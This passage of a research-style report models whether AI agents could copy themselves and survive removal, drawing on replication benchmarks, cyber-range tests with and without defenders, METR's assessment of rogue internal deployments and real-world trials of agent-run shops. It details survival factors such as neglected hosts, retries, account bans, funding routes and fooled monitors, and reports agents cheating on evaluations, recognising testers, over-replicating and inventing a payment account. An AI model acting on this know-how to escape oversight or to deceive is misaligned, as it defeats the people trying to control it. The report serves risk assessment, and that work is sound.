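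If this happens with real agents, a test of a few copies could miss a danger that appears only with hundreds. But the threshold depends heavily on how much agents gain from working together, a value Crawley and Tanaka assumed. Halving it raises the threshold from 463 agents to about 13,400. The model also keeps the removal rate constant as the population grows, although a larger group would probably attract more attention. Crawley and Tanaka present it as a toy model and do not claim that today's agents are close to such a threshold.

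### When hosts run out and both sides learn

In the birth-death model, a population that escapes early extinction grows forever. Real agents would run out of machines that they can break into and run on. What happens then depends on whether a machine is still vulnerable after its owner cleans it.

If it is, the population settles at a level where new infections balance removals. With the numbers from the example and an average life of 10 days, that level is 28% of vulnerable machines. If owners also fix the weakness whenever they clean a machine, a worm that becomes established infects about half of the vulnerable machines before dying out. *Internet malware propagation* (2026) uses a more detailed model of this kind, in which some machines recover or receive protection and others relapse. An AI worm would probably fall between the two cases, since it could look for a second weakness after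 an owner had fixed the first.

*AgentWorm* (2026), a paper on attacks that spread from one AI agent to another, contains a projection of the first kind. Its figures imply that the infection would settle at 95% to 97% of agents. This level depends partly on the assumption that people clear only 5% of infections per cycle of interaction between agents, a rate chosen to represent occasional manual oversight. If people cleared half of the infections per cycle, the level would fall to roughly 36% to 58%. The projected spread starts from measured attack success rates, but the removal rate was not measured.

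Removal rates can also fall over time, even if no agent learns anything. Suppose half of the copies are on closely watched machines and last 5 days on average, while the other half are on neglected machines and last 50. At first, defenders remove copies at a rate of 11% a day. After a month, almost all of the copies left from the original group are on neglected machines, and the rate is close to 2% a day. An estimate from the first week would greatly overstate how easily defenders could remove the population.

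Learning would add to this effect. At best, inheriting notes raised the success rate of Anthropic's agents by a factor of almost 1.9. If *b* in the worked example rose as much, the average life copies need would fall from 7.2 to 3.9 days. Agents that learned to avoid detection would also lower *d*.

Defenders also learn, so although the first copy may be hard to recognise, many others can search for the same signs once a security company has analysed it. The chance of survival depends heavily on when defenders learn. *Soft Selective Sweeps in Evolutionary Rescue*, a paper on population genetics, contains a formula for populations whose birth and death rates change over time. In the example, the formula gives a single founder a 64% chance of lasting if copies always live 20 days on average, but less than 5% if they live only 5 days on average during the first month and 20 days after that.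 A month of determined defence at the beginning would therefore stop most attempts, even if the defenders relaxed afterwards.

If defenders need a month to reach that level, extinction still follows, but more slowly. With an average life of 20 days in the first month and 5 days after that, a single founder would have about 14 descendants on average at the end of the month. That average would take roughly six more weeks to fall back to one.

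### Chained steps and retries

The copying rate *b* also depends on a long series of steps, so it can be low even when the success rate on each step is high. An agent that needs ten steps and has a 90% chance of completing each one gets through all ten only 35% of the time.

Retries can make an agent much more likely to complete a series of steps. With five independent attempts at the whole series, the chance of at least one success rises from 35% to 88%. If the agent can repeat a failed step without starting over, one extra try at each step raises the chance to 90%.

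These gains disappear if the first failure leads to a ban, because the agent's chance of success is then back to 35%. In practice, a failure might lead to a ban only some of the time. If each failed attempt at the series carries a 10% risk of a ban and the agent can otherwise keep trying, it has an 84% chance of eventually succeeding. At a 50% risk, the chance is 52%.

The gains from retrying also depend on failures being independent. An agent that fails an identity check because it has no valid document will fail that check every time, and more attempts only give the company more chances to notice the agent.

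Test scores are easy to misread because they differ in how many attempts they allow. In its original 2025 RepliBench results, AISI counted a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on this measure in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. If all attempts were independent and had the same chance of success, a score of 50% would require a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt. The ten-attempt score would be more relevant for an agent probing thousands of neglected devices, while the per-attempt rate would be more relevant for an agent dealing with a bank that closes accounts at the first sign of fraud.

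### The money condition

An agent can survive a ban on one account if it can open another. But a new account costs money, perhaps for a deposit, a fee or proof of identity. An agent that funds itself has to earn this back before it loses the account, so it can continue only if its net daily income, multiplied by the average life of an account in days, exceeds the cost of opening one.

Suppose an agent earns $30 a day and rents a GPU for $1 an hour, or $24 a day, which leaves $6 a day. If a new account costs $60, accounts must last more than 10 days on average for the agent to make a profit. If it earned $27 a day, they would have to last more than 20 days. If it still earned $30 but the rent rose to $1.50 an hour, it would lose money however long they lasted. These amounts are all assumptions, but they show that when the margin is thin, a small change in earnings or rent can determine whether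 the agent can cover its costs.

The money condition has the same form as the condition for growth in the birth-death model. An agent with a net income of $6 a day can afford a new $60 account every 10 days, so *b* is 0.1. If accounts last 15 days on average, *d* is about 0.067, and the agent can pay for replacements faster than it loses accounts. It could still fail if several accounts were banned early on, so it would be much safer starting with enough savings for several accounts.

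An agent that hijacks machines does not need to meet this condition, but it pays in the form of a higher removal rate.

### Which numbers are missing

Running a test for longer would not by itself show how quickly an agent would be removed outside the laboratory. The Toronto worm faced no defenders, and would have faced none even if its test had lasted a year. Researchers can add removals to a sandbox, as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) did with an automated process that periodically reduced the services an agent was running. Such a test shows how an agent copes with a removal rate that the researchers chose, but not how quickly real administrators, hosting companies and police would act.

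The copying rate is better known, but only for prepared networks. Estimating it for the internet would require knowing how long an agent takes to find a suitable machine, how often its attempts to copy itself there succeed, and how many such machines exist.

No one has measured the daily chance that one action removes every copy, and the 1% used above is only an illustration. That chance would differ greatly between an agent with one provider account and a population that uses several models on unrelated machines. The money condition depends on how much agents can earn, what a new account costs them and how long they can keep it. Trials in the live economy have begun to measure earnings, but they provide little evidence of how long an agent can keep an account that a company is trying to close.

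Botnet lifetimes are probably the closest available substitute for a removal rate, although human operators repair most botnets. Even a rough estimate would help, because in the worked example extinction is certain with an average life of 5 days, but the chance of lasting is 64% with an average life of 20 days.

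## Experiments that give agents more help or more opposition

Researchers can change one condition of a sandbox test at a time and see how much the result changes. In 2026 several teams gave agents larger budgets and newer models, which usually raised their scores. A few put defenders on the network, which reduced scores to zero in some arrangements and made almost no difference in others.

### Larger budgets

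Testers usually limit how many tokens an agent may use, which keeps tests affordable and comparable. In March 2026, AISI and the company Irregular raised this limit on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the token limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. Even with a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

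AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect of a larger token budget as a change in time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first. To survive, an agent would have to keep running for longer than any of these tasks take, although it might spend much of that time waiting.

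Extra tokens did not help on a set of medical questions, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains where agents can check their own work, and suggests that they may be smaller where feedback is missing, late or unreliable.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, also let models submit one answer after another. In some runs, including all those on cyber tasks, the models found out whether each answer was correct. An agent that copies itself would get similar feedback on part of its work, since it can check whether a new copy responds. But it might not learn that an administrator had noticed it until the machine went offline. The budget results are therefore better evidence about making copies than about staying hidden.

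### Newer models and better harnesses

A newer AI system can make an almost impossible task easy within a year. The research organisation RAND gave people eight hours to work on a set of hacking challenges with AI chatbots from August 2025, and they almost never solved the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. Both the model and the harness had changed, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

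In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues varied help and opposition separately. Their agents attacked a practice network of 15 machines containing 27 flags, pieces of text that an attacker has to find. Working alone, Claude Opus 4.5 found at most 8 flags and Opus 4.6 found 14. The difference probably exaggerates the improvement, because 8 of the 10 runs with Opus 4.5 ended early after lost connections and other technical failures.

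Opus 4.6 did no better with a more elaborate harness in which one agent could create and direct others, again finding 14 flags. The Toronto worm, by contrast, owed much of its success to its harness, possibly because its small model had more weaknesses for a harness to make up for.

### Why a low score may be misleading

Elicitation is the effort testers make, through the harness, prompts and budget, to bring out a model's full ability. If they do too little, the score understates what the model can do. AISI points out that testers can't tell from a pass rate alone how many more tasks a model could solve with further engineering, and that software bugs can also lower the rate. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI reports that it found refusals and faulty use of tools when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts of its own tests. A refusal counts as a failure unless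 testers separate the two, as Palisade did.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and tried to hide who was running it. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A model that knows it is in a test could score too low by deliberately doing badly, or too high by looking for shortcuts. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. In the experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a team of agents appeared to find 19 flags on the 15-machine network, but the researchers accepted only 14 because the agents had looked up published solutions. Nobody appears to have measured how much test recognition has changed the results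 of replication tests.

### A 32-step attack without defenders

AISI's best-known test of a long attack is The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps.

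In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the first simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three. The improvement was probably real, because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise on the first attack alone could be luck.

These results depend on fast hardware as well as a capable model. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens. Anthropic's 15 TV boxes produced about 34,000 tokens a day, at which rate 30 million would take about 2.4 years. The actual time would be shorter, because models process input faster than they generate output, but an agent running on those boxes would still be far too slow for this kind of attack.

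Mythos Preview is also a closed model, so a self-hosted agent could not simply download it. AISI found in 2026 that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, an open model would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. It could take longer, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of AISI's previous trend (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*).

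The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI plans to build test networks with active monitoring and real-time response. None of the posts listed on its blog by 25 November 2026 announced results from such a network.

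### Networks with active defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested an attacker against active defenders, which were AI agents that could isolate machines, change passwords and stop suspicious programs during the attack. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, had one hour to collect flags. The team tried several arrangements of defenders on a network of 6 machines and another of 30.

| Defenders | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
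|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender in control of all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on a single machine made little difference, because the attacker went through other machines with the same weakness. When defenders covered every machine, the attacker captured nothing. Full coverage was also cheap, at $1.31 to $6.41 per session for a single defender in control of the whole network.

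According to the paper's summary, defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, but that range describes the best arrangements. With one defender on one machine, the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags.

The results with full coverage also overstate how well the defenders would do in practice. On the 30-machine network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. This stopped the attacker, but a real company could not work like that for long. The defenders knew the layout of the network and had administrator access, as real defenders often would. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company, or for CYBER RANGES, which supplied two more realistic networks for the study.

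On those two networks, the defender had a 30-minute head start. In a military scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines when nobody opposed it and none when it faced a defender. In a company scenario, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its previous speed and reduced the number of machines it took over by 45%, but did not stop it.

The company scenario also shows that a defender can detect an intruder quickly and still fail to remove it. A smaller defender model, alias2-mini, noticed the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 in the same role. But it failed to change passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The network also contained malicious software from an earlier simulated intrusion. The smaller model cleaned up such software, but Opus 4.6 did not, although it defended better against the new attacker.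 This is a single case, but an agent already established on the network might have outlasted the better defender.

Defenders must also avoid doing too much damage themselves. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested automated defenders and human operators against attacks in 134 episodes. The automated defender that kept the damage from attacks lowest also had the highest defence costs, partly because it disabled many machines. The human operators were best at avoiding false alerts. A company that wants to keep its services running has to tolerate some suspicious activity, which could benefit an agent trying to survive.

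AISI tested its agents against real detection systems on a copy of its own research platform. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, one model started with an ordinary researcher's access and found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of their aggressive behaviour. The exercise did not measure how long the agents could have stayed on the platform if someone had acted on the alerts. AISI has since fixed the flaws the agents found.

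### Unauthorised agents inside AI companies

In its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed what agents could do inside real companies. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information about how the companies used them.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. A second edition, planned for late 2026, does not appear to be out yet.

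The agents' strengths and weaknesses help explain this judgement. METR found that, when progress was easy to check, they could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which matter more for staying on a network than for getting into it.

A self-hosted agent would have some advantages over one running inside a company. A company can switch off its own machines and may be able to read the agent's reasoning. A METR researcher who took the place of an AI model inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they have to write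 out their reasoning on difficult tasks. Defenders could not normally read a self-hosted agent's reasoning.

An agent inside a company, however, starts with computing power, access to internal systems and one of the best models available. An outside agent would have to obtain all of these, so METR's judgement is not a direct estimate of an agent's chance of survival elsewhere.

### Unfamiliar surroundings

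Besides defenders, an agent that moved from a test network to the internet would meet tools and error messages it had not seen in training. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to use tools for simple geographical queries and calculations. After training, they renamed the tools, changed the format of the results, made some tools return errors or nothing, and reversed the order in which the agent had to use them.

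Performance fell to varying degrees, both for the model trained on worked examples and for the one trained by rewarding correct answers. The model trained on examples tended to rely on memorised tool names. The researchers also scored how quickly an agent gave up on a tool that did not work. An agent that switched after one failed call scored 1, while one that made three failed calls scored 0.14.

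A small model trained on narrow tasks is weak evidence about how much performance a leading model would lose. It does show that an agent can score well in familiar surroundings by relying on details that will change. Lv and colleagues propose adding errors and noise to the training examples to make agents more robust, so this weakness may be temporary.

### Replication under pressure

Most replication tests instruct the agent to copy itself. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead gave agents ordinary work for which extra copies were useful, and checked whether the agents made more than they needed. In one task, an agent had to keep an online service responding quickly as the number of users rose and fell, and could start more copies of the service when demand was high.

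Two of the 21 models show why a model's ability to replicate should be measured separately from its inclination to do so. Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both made a working copy in all ten trials. But Qwen made more copies than the task required in every trial, 66 in total, while Claude never exceeded the requirement and made 20. A test that recorded only whether each model could replicate would have given them the same score.

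The results also depended on the instructions. When Zhang and colleagues told agents not to use the cluster's resources, OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in 20% of trials instead of 90%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making them. Claude Sonnet 4 had never made too many copies before, but it still made copies in every trial, so a model that is restrained in one respect may not be in another.

Over half of the agents strongly tended to replicate uncontrollably, but this is weak evidence of whether they could survive. In the service task, the agent could start a copy with one command on machines it already had permission to manage. It did not have to break in, pay for anything or move a model's weights, and nobody tried to remove the copies.

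### Adaptation on both sides

In the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the attacker changed its plan without human advice. When a defender secured one web server, the attacker got in through another. When two attempts to take full control of a machine failed because the weaknesses had been patched, it found a different way.

Agents can also build on one another's work. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using another model's progress on the same target. An owner who only partly repairs a machine could therefore leave the next agent with an easier job. Like the Toronto worm's use of public documentation, reusing another agent's progress would raise an agent's copying rate.

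There is less evidence that agents can adapt to an opponent who defends the whole network. The attacker found no way past such defenders in an hour. Even on the undefended 30-machine network, it never discovered the route to the last ten flags. More time might have helped, since larger budgets improved results so much elsewhere, but the defenders would also have had longer to fix what they had missed or broken.

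Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers, so progress in AI could help both sides. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper about European cybersecurity law, cites 23 contests in which AI agents attacked and defended systems. Defenders patched 54.3% of the weaknesses, while attackers gained initial access 28.3% of the time. But when a defence counted only if it kept the service running and prevented every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

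The paper's conclusion that attack and defence are balanced is too strong, since 23 contests could easily fail to reveal a moderate advantage for either side. The contests also used the same agent software as *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

AISI's exercise on its own platform is more practical evidence that AI can help defenders. The whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens, and AISI fixed flaws that its engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed. The project still needed experienced staff to separate serious problems from false alarms.

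AI defenders can protect only the machines that somebody runs them on. A company might cover its whole network for a few dollars per session, but household devices that nobody watches would stay just as exposed. Better AI defence would therefore raise the removal rate most on machines that people already look after, giving agents more reason to settle on neglected ones.

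## Agents that must earn money and keep accounts open

An agent can rent a machine like any other customer instead of hiding on other people's neglected devices. Renting gives it better hardware, and no owner has a reason to search for an intruder. But it has to pay the bills, and it depends on companies that can refuse its business or close its accounts.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an AI agent could acquire its own resources and keep running without continuing human involvement. The researchers, from the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley, call such an agent self-sovereign and consider it a near-term possibility. Their paper analyses existing technology and does not include an experiment.

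### Earning, paying, copying and adapting

The paper describes a loop in which an agent earns money online, pays for its computing, uses the surplus to rent another machine for a copy of itself, and changes its methods when prices or rules change. In the paper's example, an agent earns $5 by designing a poster and spends $0.75 on running costs.

Qu and colleagues divide the path to this point into four levels. At the first, a person supplies the agent's accounts and money. An agent reaches the second level when its expected income over some period, E[*R*], covers its costs:

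E[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(servers) + *C*(transaction fees) + *C*(failures and retries).

At the third level, the agent starts new copies faster than others remove them, which is the condition *b* > *d* from the birth-death model. At the fourth level, it can also rewrite its own strategies and code.

The researchers think most of the parts already exist. Whoever holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it, so an agent can own a wallet without proving who it is. Software can rent and set up cloud servers, and some companies that sell computing or access to language models accept cryptocurrency.

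They see four gaps. Nobody has shown that an agent can earn a living continuously in an open market, because most benchmarks set one isolated task at a time. Online platforms try to detect and ban automated accounts. Other people may trick an agent into handing over its money. And an agent that keeps changing its methods may spoil the ones that worked. An agent at the second level may also depend on one account tied to an identity, and closing that account would stop it however much money it has.

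The parts exist, but that is limited evidence that they would work together, for the same reason that a good average score on RepliBench did not mean an agent could replicate. Trials in real businesses come closer to testing the whole earning part of the loop.

### Office vending machines

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to people who pressed for them, and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

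The shop was sheltered because Andon Labs restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler, and the agent's email tool could not send real emails.

The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, with better tools. According to Anthropic's second report (2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the business grew to four machines in three cities. Making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price was one of the most effective changes. Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive, but this did little good. The second agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

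Much of the improvement therefore came from the harness, which an agent outside a trial could also use. The human help would be harder to replace. Claudius could not pay for anything itself, so every purchase involved a person. People also caught the agents' mistakes. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing a future price for onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

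The profits also depended on fairly friendly customers. Anthropic says it helped that its employees had begun to tire of pushing for discounts. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters who got their own machine manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt. An agent with money on the open internet would meet people with stronger motives to manipulate it.

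Sales were small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts total sales across seven machines at just over $14,000, before costs.

### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop selling books, candles and household goods, and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna used Claude models and had a $100,000 budget and a corporate credit card. On its own, it found decorators online, instructed them by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

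The shop has lost money steadily. After five months, just over $60,000 of the budget was left, according to *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), an article in the German trade publication etailment. Income was about $20,000, or roughly $133 a day, about a quarter of the $500 a day that Luna had estimated the shop needed to break even. Andon Labs also owed Anthropic about $20,000 for the use of its models.

Even these figures probably leave out some costs that Andon Labs paid separately. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a lease at $7,500 a month, which comes to $37,500 over five months. The budget fell by $40,000 despite $20,000 of income, so spending was about $60,000. Rent and the $20,000 AI bill would account for $57,500 of that, leaving only about $2,500 for stock and two employees' wages.

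An online agent would not need a shop or staff, so we can infer little about its prospects from most of these losses. The AI bill is more relevant. Luna's models cost as much as the shop took in, which left nothing to pay for goods. A cheaper model would reduce the bill but might run the business worse.

Some causes of the shop's poor results look fixable. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25, and ordered too many kinds of scented candle. Luna's trouble with long-term memory may matter more for an agent that has to last for months. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes how Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for the policy.

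Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes such businesses as having zero human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). But World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元* reports that his co-founder Axel Backlund told reporters people always supervise high-stakes decisions. Andon Labs also signed the shop's lease, helped with permits, and legally employs the staff. The founders did not expect the shop to make much money, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

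The company's café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, had a better start. It took in more than $4,000 in its first 14 days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. One customer paid Mona $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it. If the revenue figure includes both deals, they made up almost a third of it.

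Part of this success was probably due to novelty. Euronews (2026) reported that many customers came to see an AI manager at work. An agent that others are trying to remove could not attract customers this way, because it cannot advertise that it is an AI. The café was still unprofitable in November, according to the Vietnamese news site Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). Mona had stopped ordering fresh food in the summer to avoid waste, and customers who wanted lunch were walking out.

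| Trial | Length | Financial result | Main human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase | About a month in 2025 | Lost money | Supplying and restocking the shop |
| Office shops, second phase | Several months in 2025 | Loss-making weeks became rare | Approving every purchase, restocking, settling problems with customers |
| Andon Market | Five months to September 2026 | About $20,000 in income, and a $100,000 budget down to just over $60,000 | Signing the lease, employing staff, supervising important decisions |
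| Andon Café | April to November 2026 | Over $4,000 in revenue in the first 14 days, but still unprofitable in November | Preparing and serving the drinks |

### Freelance work and stories of agents that paid their way

Online work suits agents better than retail does. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real projects from the freelance platform Upwork, including 3D animation, game development and architectural design. Qu and colleagues conclude from this benchmark and a similar one that agents can earn enough on a range of tasks to cover their running costs.

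An agent can cover its costs in a benchmark even if it rarely succeeds, because attempts are cheap compared with human wages. If a project pays $200 and an attempt costs $5, the agent breaks even when clients accept one project in 40. On a real platform, the other 39 clients would complain, and the agent would soon get no more work or lose its account. A freelancer therefore has to succeed much more often to keep a reputation than to break even.

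Qu and colleagues cite a man who reported on LinkedIn that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention a model whose developer puts its operating cost at about $1 an hour, or $168 for a week of continuous use. At that income and cost, an agent would keep about $32 a week. But an anecdote about one good week is not evidence of a lasting income, and a platform could easily stop paying for mass-produced posts.

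Other stories involve cryptocurrency. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, a blogger describes giving an agent a wallet with $50,000 and access to trading services. The loss is nine times the original sum, so the wallet had presumably gained value first. Qu and colleagues point out that most agents with their own wallets have a single source of income, usually issuing novelty coins. This income can be large, but it depends on publicity and could disappear suddenly.

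### Controls that a sandbox leaves out

In an ordinary sandbox, no company can decide to stop doing business with the agent. Outside, several can.

Banks, payment companies and many online platforms check a customer's identity, typically by asking for an official document. An agent has no legal identity of its own, but people could remove this obstacle by lending it an account or identity.

Payment companies also score transactions for fraud risk, using signs such as the age of an account and unusual spending. They can block a payment or hold money while they investigate. Because this scoring continues after an account opens, an agent that succeeds in opening one may still lose access to its earnings later.

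Cloud companies commonly limit how much computing power, especially GPUs, a new customer can rent. These quotas would slow an agent that needs to add copies quickly, but they would not stop one that needs only a single machine. In the birth-death model, quotas lower *b* and account closures raise *d*.

Platforms where an agent might find work or customers often forbid automated accounts. A model provider can also cut off an agent that relies on its model, even if the agent still has money and a machine to run on.

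Some users' complaints suggest that companies can act within about a day. The blogger with the trading agent writes that LinkedIn banned a friend the day after he set up OpenClaw, the open-source agent software. In *WARNING*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports losing an account about a day after trying a tool that broke the company's terms. In *WORD OF CAUTION*, on the same forum, another customer says Google froze a company's entire Google Cloud account after the company used OpenClaw with Google's Gemini models. The freeze had lasted six days when the customer posted.

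These three anecdotes come from people with a grievance. People who use the same software for months without trouble have no reason to post about it, so we cannot infer from the complaints how long an account usually lasts. None of the three users appears to have been hiding anything, so a more cautious agent might keep its account longer, although one that commits fraud would probably attract more attention than a hobbyist.

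In the Google Cloud case, the customer had used Google's own backup tools, so the freeze locked the backups too. A shared failure of this kind could remove all of an agent's copies at once.

### How much money survival requires

Earning money may not be the main obstacle to survival as this report defines it, although the shop trials make it look that way. Qwen3.6-27B, the open model that replicated most often in Palisade's test, needs one GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $2,160 to $4,320 for ninety days. At $1 an hour, the $60,000 left in Luna's budget would pay for almost seven years.

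If a person gave an agent a few thousand dollars and no further help, the agent could run for months without earning anything. An agent that stole that much could do the same. A provider-dependent agent could spend even less by staying idle most of the time, but it would then be slow to notice someone trying to remove it.

The agent must earn money to last for years or pay for a growing number of copies. Earning also matters if companies keep closing its accounts. In the earlier example of an agent that makes $6 a day after rent and pays $60 for each new account, daily bans would cost ten times its net income and use up savings of $3,000 in less than two months. If bans came every three months, the cost of new accounts would hardly matter.

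For the first few months, then, how long an agent's accounts stay open matters more than its business skill. The shop trials did not measure this, because the accounts belonged to a legitimate company that wanted the agent to keep them.

### Whether one working route is enough

Commercial controls could starve an agent of resources because nearly every step in the ordinary economy goes through a company that can refuse service. The agent needs a place to find work, a way to receive payment, and a host that accepts its money. If it loses any of these, it has to find a replacement before its savings run out.

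Qu and colleagues reply that such control "affects prevalence, not existence". An agent could spread itself over several hosting companies and countries and keep its money in a wallet no bank can freeze. If one company turns it away, it can look for another that does not check who its customers are.

To keep running, an agent needs a complete route from earning income to buying computing. Suppose each route has four steps, and each step has a 50% chance of being open to the agent. A single route would then work about 6% of the time. With ten independent routes, the chance that at least one works would be about 48%, and with 30 it would be about 86%. These numbers are only an illustration, and real routes are less independent because many companies use the same fraud-detection services. Still, a test with one bank and one cloud company could understate the chances of an agent that can keep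 looking. The agent also needs money at the start, because each failed attempt costs money.

The possible routes differ in which obstacle they remove.

Cryptocurrency makes it easier to hold and spend money, but it doesn't provide an income. Most clients for ordinary work pay through platforms and banks, so an agent that wants cryptocurrency has fewer customers. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) argues that agents with their own wallets already trade, sell analysis and spend the proceeds on decentralised computing networks, without an institution's permission. Some can run inside sealed hardware that even the person who launched them can't inspect or control. It is easier to establish that such agents are allowed to operate than that they make a profit, but if they can cover their costs reliably, the argument that controls would cut off an agent's funds becomes much weaker.

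Payments between machines could widen the market. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a system in which agents have identities independent of any human operator and build reputations from records of their past work. Customers in such a market would not expect to deal with a person, so an unsupported agent would stand out less. This is still a proposal, and companies that build such markets could add identity checks.

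An agent that makes money through crime doesn't need to satisfy customers. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue may discover that illegal work pays better, even if nobody intended this. But victims of fraud report it, which gives payment companies and police leads. An agent that runs on stolen computing has no computing bill, but it is removed more often.

The one-route reply is therefore strongest for a few agents with modest needs. Companies would see little unusual about a single agent that pays for one GPU from savings. A thousand copies would cost at least $24,000 a day to run, and their accounts and payments would be similar in ways that fraud detection is designed to find.

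How easily the copies could be stopped would also depend on how they share their money. If they all drew on one wallet, whoever controlled it could stop them by withdrawing the funds. Separate wallets would make the copies more robust but less attractive to a developer who wants a return. Qu and colleagues expect that the first such systems would probably pay some of their earnings to their developers, because profit is the obvious reason to build them.

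### The trials used cooperative agents

All the shop trials used agents trained to be helpful and law-abiding. Anthropic suspects that much of Claudius's poor judgement came from this training, which led it to treat customers like friends. Luna let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. Petersson has said more ruthless models made more profit in tests, according to etailment.

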